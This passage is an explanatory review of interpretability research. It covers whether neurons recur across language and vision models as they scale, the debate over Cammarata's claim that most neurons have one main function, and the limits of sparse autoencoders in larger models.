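If β is 2, the tenth feature is worth a hundredth as much as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score, *s*ᵣ, which is the variation in its best neuron that comes from the feature, divided by the variation that comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that three quarters of the neuron's variation comes from that feature.

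The model assumes that training sets these scores to make the total benefit as large as possible:

maximise Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

Here *N* is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The limit exists because a fixed number of neurons can carry only a limited amount of variation. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so making a muddled feature clearer helps more than perfecting one that is already clear.

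At the best allocation, nothing is gained by moving a little of the budget from one feature to another. The benefit of the last bit of isolation, *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), must therefore be equal for every feature that gets any. If the budget runs out at rank *r*₀, where the score is zero, then

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features up to that rank, and zero for the rest. Adding up the scores shows that the budget needed grows roughly as *r*₀^β, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed score grows at the same rate. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 in the measurements corresponds to a β between 2 and about 1.4.

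For example, when β = 2, a network needs a little over four times as many neurons to isolate features up to rank 20 instead of rank 10.

| Feature's rank | Isolation score, smaller network | Isolation score, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 2 | 24 | 99 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a neuron is clean enough to recur when its feature scores at least 3. The smaller network has five such neurons and the larger one has ten, so their number doubles while the network quadruples in size. The recurring neurons are also cleaner in the larger network, with an average score of 61 instead of 28. Features beyond rank 20 have to share neurons. Two networks will mix these features differently, so their mixed neurons don't match.

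The mathematical model predicts that as neural networks grow, shared neurons become more selective while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

Much of this follows from an assumption about superposition, namely that a network always has more features than neurons and that the number of features grows at least as fast as the network. That may be false if the training data limits how many features are useful. Dravid and colleagues also didn't measure β separately, so the power law alone is weak support for their explanation. The prediction about selectivity is a better test of that explanation.

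### Do the shared neurons get clearer?

Dravid and colleagues measured how narrowly each neuron in a language model affects the output. They compared the neuron's output vector with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary, then calculated the excess kurtosis of the results. This statistic is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest and close to zero when the values follow a bell curve. In Pythia, the average rose with model size among shared neurons, but fell slightly and stayed near zero among the others. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

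However, kurtosis is only a stand-in for clarity, because a neuron can have one clear meaning without favouring a few particular words. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond only to French, or only to patent documents, and a neuron like that might make a wide range of words slightly more likely.

For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated a neuron, using maps of where the neuron was active in each image. As the models grew, the share of neurons judged to have a single feature rose among the shared neurons and fell among the others. As a check on these judgments, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, where chance was 50%.

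This could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. Units drawn at random would mostly be unshared, so improvement in the shared minority would barely change the average. But nobody has checked this on Zimmermann and colleagues' nine models. Most of those were convolutional networks, while Dravid and colleagues studied transformers.

### From general text to code

The mathematical model also implies that larger networks should have shared neurons for rarer things, since isolation reaches further down the ranking. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each shared neuron in Pythia and sorted them by type of document. As the models grew, more of the passages came from code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the data, and fewer came from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture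 and amount of text, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. Randomly chosen unshared neurons showed no such shift.

A shared neuron can be very specific. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of one in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They took the functions that activated it most, up to the total size of the real JavaScript set. The selection was almost perfect, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98. An unshared neuron from the same layer scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection.

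An AI model had labelled both neurons as JavaScript neurons after seeing the passages that activated them most. The second turned out to respond to web code more broadly, including a lot of PHP. One pair of neurons can't establish a general rule, but it shows how misleading the top examples can be. Gurnee and colleagues had given the same warning about a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responded to many unrelated phrases not apparent from its top 20 examples. The vision test relied on top examples too, so some neurons that GPT-5.4 judged clear may be less clear than they looked. When Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 more images per neuron, it judged fewer neurons clear, though the gap between shared and unshared neurons remained.

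### What a missing match means

The falling proportion of shared neurons does not necessarily mean that neurons are becoming harder to interpret, because a neuron can fail to match for reasons unrelated to how clear it is.

The model families had different training data, so the models may have learned different things. A neuron for something that only one model learned about has no counterpart in the others, however clear that neuron is.

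Two models may also divide the same concept differently. If one model has a single neuron for capitals and the other has three specialised ones, at most one of the three can be a mutual closest match. Both models could therefore be entirely readable and still share few neurons. If larger models split features more finely, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, this alone could make the shared fraction fall with size. The similar exponents under the looser matching rule are some evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out.

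*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These neurons can't match anything, and they don't need explaining. They might account for part of the falling share in OPT, although the comparison of Pythia with GPT-2, which leaves OPT out, gave a similar trend.

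A neuron that recurs across models isn't necessarily clear or important. Two models could learn the same mixture of concepts, and correlated activity doesn't show how a neuron affects the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) analysed five small GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found that removing the neurons they shared made their predictions significantly worse. It's unclear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on its shared neurons. If typical answers depend mostly on them, their small share of the network matters less.

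Dravid and colleagues studied only language models that had finished pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They don't know how later training, such as the reinforcement learning that developers use to make chatbots and agents, changes the shared neurons.

Researchers could test more directly whether unshared neurons are readable by sampling them at random from a large model and trying to describe each one with as many concepts as it needs. Nick Cammarata, who came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, argued in 2026 that most neurons in one open language model have one main function. His claim is hard to reconcile with the view that the vast majority of neurons are mixed.

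## Can the neurons of today's large models be read directly?

Researchers can now write short, fairly accurate descriptions of most neurons they have examined in recent open models, at least for the inputs that activate those neurons strongly. They disagree about how much of a model these descriptions explain.

Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse autoencoders, which weakened one reason for training a second network to interpret the first. The debate reached a wider audience in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the 26,000-word essay as an informal working hypothesis. It marks a change of mind for him, since he helped to find one of the field's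 main examples of superposition. He also started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons.

If networks are tangled, researchers have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them, and then study that instead. Their findings depend on how well the second network imitates the original. If neurons are readable as they stand, researchers can skip the extra training. The answer is also of commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

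### Two famous examples from InceptionV1

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the best-known example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If so, the neuron always responded to a single feature, and "cats and cars" was a poor description of it. This is easy to test, because the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

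The other example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This is useful only if some later neuron recovers the feature, and Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

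That removes some of the evidence for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to store features this way. The lack of a second circuit is also only weak evidence, because many researchers stopped studying individual neurons once they believed neurons were tangled.

### Retraining the network

Researchers who studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that the network had more concepts to represent than neurons, so it combined unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Many different combinations would work about equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts would tell a researcher almost nothing about the others.

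Cammarata instead blames the architecture and tools too weak to make sense of the result. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer techniques designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. This is a good experiment because a shortage of neurons should have affected the improved network just as badly.

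Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Where a small network has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, a larger one has many neurons for specific cars. The smaller network's neurons are less precise, but he doesn't find them combining cars with unrelated things.

These networks are still small by current standards. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million parameters, so even if the original was the smallest in the series, the largest would have only about 2 billion. It also only sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A language model trained on much of the internet has far more to learn, and it might have too few neurons for it, even if an image classifier has enough.

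The result also seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, in which people found newer vision models no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. But the people in that experiment were crowd workers who judged each unit from a handful of images, while Cammarata had spent many months studying neurons and circuits. The newer models also differed from InceptionV1 in many ways besides the improvements he added.

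If Cammarata is right about how neurons divide, the share of neurons that recur across models may fall as models grow partly because large networks divide the same concept differently. This doesn't explain why Dravid and colleagues found that unshared vision neurons were less likely to have a single feature as models grew. However, they used GPT-5.4 to judge each neuron's top images, and it would count one feature as two if it missed a V shape shared by the images.

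### How a neuron picks up extra jobs

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds new functions related to its existing ones, and these can lead to further functions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

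He first came across the idea while working on a 2021 paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, but he hadn't yet watched neurons develop over training. He has since retrained the original version of InceptionV1, which still produces messy later layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They too had expanded to cover related concepts.

This kind of explanation proves little when it is based only on a finished network, because a determined researcher can connect almost any two concepts through a few plausible steps. Watching the steps happen in order during training is better evidence, and predicting a neuron's next function before it appears would be better still. Outside researchers can do neither if the developer publishes only the model's final weights.

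Even if recursive generalization explains every confusing neuron, networks could still use superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. A language model with tens of billions of parameters has more than a million neurons, all writing to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Their output directions must therefore overlap, even if each neuron is clear on its own. A neuron can still pick out one feature from the stream if its nonlinearity removes enough of the interference. So Cammarata's evidence is mainly about whether neurons are good units to study, and much less about whether the stream holds more features than it has dimensions.

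### What does "90% of poles" mean?

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often alongside smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Both matter because of how feed-forward blocks work in many recent models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and combines them:

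activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is strongly active, and the sign of *u* determines whether that activation is positive or negative.

| Gate *g* | Value *u* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
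| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A neuron's activation pushes the residual stream along the neuron's output vector when it is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, so strong positive and strong negative activations can serve different functions.

Counting poles makes a model's neurons look clearer than counting whole neurons does. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. A neuron with two clear poles may also have two unrelated jobs, which a researcher can tell apart by sign but has to describe separately. In a model of this size, even 2% to 4% of poles is something like 100,000.

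The figure also depends on where researchers draw the line for weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It counts as a neuron for the Titanic alone only if the threshold is high enough to exclude those weaker responses. Researchers also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept or two.

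The threshold is commonly set as either a top percentage of a neuron's activations or a fraction of its maximum, and the two can give different answers. Suppose a neuron responds to the Titanic, which comes up on one token in 10,000. A researcher who looks at the neuron's top 3% of activations will see 300 tokens for every one about the ship, and most of them will seem unrelated. A threshold of half the neuron's maximum would remove most of those, but it might also hide a real second function that only causes moderate activations. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to every neuron and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range.

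A poor tool can also make a neuron look mixed. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text. They came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. When Cammarata and his colleagues looked more closely at the strong activations of some sets of neurons, they estimated that closer to 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

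Neurons seemed much harder to interpret in 2023. Cammarata points out that the median neuron in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model, scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. His own project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools and the standards for what counts as a neuron having one job have all changed since then. Running the new audit on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

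Other researchers have yet to check the 90% figure. In late November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study that would do so.

Cammarata also says that he and his colleagues found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike. The first claim matters most for the future of interpretability, because it would mean that neurons stay readable close to the frontier. He left the details to a companion paper, which came out on November 10 and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. There is therefore much less published evidence for the claim about trillions of parameters than for the claims about the two Qwen models.

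### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), is more rigorous than the essay. It examines what the network uses a neuron for rather than what the neuron responds to. It traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, then groups activations with similar circuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way.

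Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Weighting modes by their effect makes sense for ordinary use, but it gives little weight to rare behaviour. A mode that appears in one activation out of a thousand will barely affect the average, even if it is decisive when it appears. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning that summaries leave out rare and dangerous cases applies here too.

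AI research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested them in several ways.

In the detection test, the judge had to predict from the description alone whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions are about the right subject, but not that they are precise, because random text is usually about something else. A judge who knew only that the Colorado neuron had something to do with American places would probably do well against random text, but worse against passages about Utah.

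A judge with high accuracy can also produce many false positives when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both active and inactive passages. It will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will actually activate the neuron. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the description to find every text that activates the neuron, though it may not matter much to someone who just wants to know what the neuron means.

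Simulation is a more demanding test. The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token, in the range where it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues measured how much damage it did to the model to remove the neuron, and how much of that damage the predicted activity repaired. The simulations recovered 73% of what was restorable:

recovery = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

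As a hypothetical example, suppose removing a neuron raises the model's prediction error by 10 units, 8 of which can be repaired. A recovery of 73% would repair 5.8 units and leave 4.2. The 2023 OpenAI score measured only how well predicted activity tracked real activity. The recovery score also reflects whether the errors affect the model's predictions, so a good result is stronger evidence that the description captures what the neuron does.

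However, the figure is for removing a single neuron. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations, the errors could cancel out or build up, and researchers can't tell which from this figure. The simulation also leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues think this is reasonable, because most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and switching off the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

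In a third test, text written from a description made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to achieve with a description that only lists what the top examples happen to have in common. But the test covers only the function described, so a neuron could pass while having a second function that nobody has noticed.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

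*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire, and tested three common objections to studying neurons.

The best-known objection to reading neurons directly is that a single neuron fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap accept this but point out that a neuron always writes along the same line in the residual stream, whatever input activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron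 contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic in the usual sense. The John neuron would count as polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and whether a neuron's inputs or outputs are more useful to look at depends on the task. Knowing that this neuron adds the word "John" helps explain why the model gave that answer. But the neuron would be a poor detector of questions about password crackers, because questions about the Bible would activate it too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs when testing them as detectors.

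The 1% figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the output vectors. The basic lens names only single tokens, so it could miss a second contribution that has no one-word name. The lens is built by averaging over text positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions add a lot of noise. Their version discards most of the noisy positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

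Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This weighs against another objection, that the same concept may look different in different layers. If it did, researchers would need a new dictionary for each layer, and a label for a neuron's output would hold only near that neuron. Instead, researchers can compare neurons from distant layers without translating between them, which should make large models easier to study.

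Their last test addressed the objection that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The objection was partly right, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it, although they have to read more neurons than if each fact had its own.

### Would the descriptions hold for unusual text?

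Researchers want to understand models mostly because the models might do something unexpected, but a description based on ordinary text may fail in those situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised this objection to Goodfire's work. Shone and Dunlap likewise cite a 2021 study which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

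The post suggests testing the descriptions on several kinds of text, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, "glitch tokens" (strings that make models behave strangely), and documents that developers give special emphasis in training, such as system prompts. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The John neuron shows how hard this standard can be to meet, because anyone who reads a question about the author of the fourth Gospel already expects the answer "John".

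Patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt may be the hardest test for reading neurons directly. Suppose a user invents the word "blick" in a prompt, defines it as a red triangle and asks questions about blicks. No neuron can have learned to represent blicks during training, so the model has to build the concept from what it already has. Correct descriptions of the neurons it uses may still not show how the model combines them.

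### Labels and explanations

Most of the well-known critics accept that Cammarata's work is interesting, or don't dispute his findings about individual neurons, but they doubt that it changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doesn't consider it a significant update to the big picture. Before the companion paper came out, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The paper's tests partly answer the first complaint but do little to answer the second.

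Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public a false impression of the field. Hilton estimated that people understand under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of units that have a recognisable job, while Hilton's is closer to what the first section called coverage. Similarly, someone who labels 90% of the variables in a chess program, such as "position of the king" and "number of pawns left", will know what the program keeps track of but may still have no idea how it chooses a move.

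Both problems can arise even in a small circuit. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 100 neurons. If Cammarata's percentages applied to the poles in such a circuit, about ten would lack a single main function, and nobody would yet understand two to four of them. A researcher would also have to work out how the other 90 or so interact and what the attention heads contribute, since neuron descriptions don't cover attention.

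Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far. He says the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

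## Do sparse autoencoders keep up with larger models?

A sparse autoencoder of fixed size reproduces a larger model's activations less accurately than a smaller model's, so researchers need a bigger dictionary and more training data to reach the same accuracy. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the method finds interpretable features in commercial models, but it has several problems that a bigger dictionary doesn't fix.

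The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers would still need a way to break it into parts even if neurons are as readable as Cammarata argues. They commonly use sparse autoencoders for this.

### How the method works

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model they are studying and record each token's activation vector at one point in the network. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce each vector from a few dictionary entries.

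The encoder takes a vector *x* and gives every entry in the dictionary a strength:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of learned weights for entry *i*, *b*ᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The dictionary has far more entries than *x* has numbers, so an autoencoder that could use them all freely could reproduce any vector with meaningless combinations. Training therefore has to discourage it from using many entries at once. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, minimises the average of this loss over all the recorded vectors:

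‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

The penalty also makes the strengths too low. Suppose an entry of length 1 should have a strength of 3, and λ is 1. Training minimises (3 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 2.5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* highest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error alone. Google DeepMind's dictionaries use another rule, JumpReLU, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope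 2*. It sets an entry's strength to zero when it is below a threshold learned for that entry, and the penalty counts the active entries instead of adding up their strengths.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier trained dictionaries on a one-layer model. To test whether the method would work on a model that people used, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

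Some entries represented abstract things. One responded to code that adds numbers, even when a function did so only by calling another function. When the researchers strongly activated this entry while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. This shows that the model uses the entry's direction, which a list of examples that activate the entry could not show.

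The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The share of dead entries, meaning those never active across 10 million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million live entries.

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of the entries were dead, mainly because they gave the encoder the same starting weights as the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead entries to account for what the live ones miss.

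To measure how much the dictionary left out, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. Changing this one layer made the model's predictions much worse, about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The same dictionary looked almost perfect on a more common measure, scoring 98.2%. This measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole vector to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the vector is set to zero, and rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 98.2% of the damage, but the increase of 0.18 could still make the model much less capable.

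### Why larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also studied models of several sizes with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. They allowed 32 active entries per token for every model. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly than in the smaller ones.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar result for open models. Dictionaries with about 32,000 entries explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B but only 74.3% in Qwen3-8B.

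Part of this difference may come from the limit on active entries. If a larger model represents more features at once, a limit of 32 will leave some out however big the dictionary is. Researchers can raise the limit, but then they have more entries to read for each token.

Rare concepts are probably another reason. Templeton and colleagues looked for entries that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked these against how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts usually had an entry and rare ones usually didn't, though larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion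 live entries, about 80 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had.

The reconstruction may still include a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that an entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But a researcher who searched for a New York City entry wouldn't find one.

Larger dictionaries also need more data, because an autoencoder needs examples of a feature to learn it. Koriagin and colleagues measured how many different activation vectors from Llama-3.1 8B a dictionary needed before adding more stopped helping. A dictionary with 16,000 entries needed 20 to 40 million and one with 128,000 entries needed 160 to 320 million, so eight times the entries took about eight times the data. Below those amounts, training repeatedly on the same vectors was a poor substitute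 for adding new ones, because repetition can't add features missing from the sample.

The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder is proportional to the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the number of training tokens, so raising both tenfold takes a hundred times as much compute. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed grew as the number of entries to the power 0.65, so a tenfold larger dictionary would take about 45 times as much compute. They don't expect this trend to continue forever, because each entry would eventually get almost no training examples.

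### The error that more entries don't remove

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active entries per token, it simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

where *n* is the number of entries and an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average vector. The table gives the formula's results for 32 and 128 active entries.

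| Entries in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries OpenAI trained, so they are only a rough guide. With 32 active entries, the dictionary must grow about 70-fold to halve the part of the error that depends on *n*. The remaining 0.20 of the error doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows.

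Nobody knows how much this remainder matters. Gao and colleagues suggest it might be noise, which researchers could safely ignore, or structure that the method can't capture. If the model stores important information in a form other than a sum of a few directions, a larger dictionary won't recover it.

It's also unclear whether the unexplained share of variance grows with model size. Koriagin and colleagues' fit for the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B leaves 24% unexplained even with an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data. But the two teams used different layers and text, so their similar figures are weak evidence about the effect of size.

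### Entries that split or absorb one another

Larger dictionaries often divide a concept into finer entries, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry for San Francisco in the dictionary with 1 million entries became two in the 4-million-entry dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-entry one. The finer entries can be just as accurate as the original, but a researcher who wants to follow one concept may have to find all of its entries.

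Absorption is more misleading. A general entry stops responding to some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specific entry responds instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "Paris" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "city" and one for what is particular to Paris. The autoencoder could use two entries at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ, or one entry that points along the sum at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower penalty, so the "city" entry ends up responding only to other cities. Anyone who used that entry to detect mentions of cities would miss Paris without any warning.

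TopK has the same incentive, because a combined entry uses one of the *k* places instead of two.

Koriagin and colleagues measured absorption in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B while varying the amount of data and the size of the dictionary. More varied data didn't reliably reduce absorption, and in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 entries it rose somewhat. Templeton and colleagues observed splitting in dictionaries for a single model. Neither result shows whether these problems get worse with model size when dictionary size is held fixed. But if larger models need larger dictionaries, splitting will probably occur in those dictionaries too.

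### Different dictionaries from the same model

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different dictionary entries if they start from different random weights. If the entries are meant to be the model's real features, at least one of the two dictionaries must be wrong or incomplete.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured how much the results vary between training runs. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M with 40 active entries per token, paired the most similar entries from different runs, and checked whether the paired entries were active on the same tokens. About 40% of the entries active in either run were active in both, which means two runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active entries per token.

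Three changes to the sparse autoencoder, used together, gave almost identical results from run to run on the simplest artificial data, where the true directions were random. The first allowed negative strengths, so that one entry could represent a concept and its opposite. The second penalised overlap between the directions of entries likely to be active together. The third replaced the encoder's single calculation with five steps, each refining the previous answer.

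The gains on real activations were smaller and less consistent:

| Version | Agreement in Pythia-160M | Agreement in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 40% | 52% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 63% | 52% |
| Overlap penalty added | 53% | 59% |
| Five-step encoder added | 38% | 36% |

The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error in both models but the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this version is hard to train. They also prove that two equally accurate autoencoders with identical dictionaries can use different entries for the same vector.

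Both models in these tests are small, and one is a vision model, so the results don't show a trend with size. Comparing model sizes should be fairly easy with Gemma Scope 2, because McDougall and colleagues released some repeat runs with different random seeds for each of its five sizes.

### Convincing features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features should be much less interesting than a trained model's. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests could distinguish the two. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. An AI model described 100 entries from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether highlighted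 words in new text activated the entry.

In many settings, descriptions of the random networks' entries scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell to around chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

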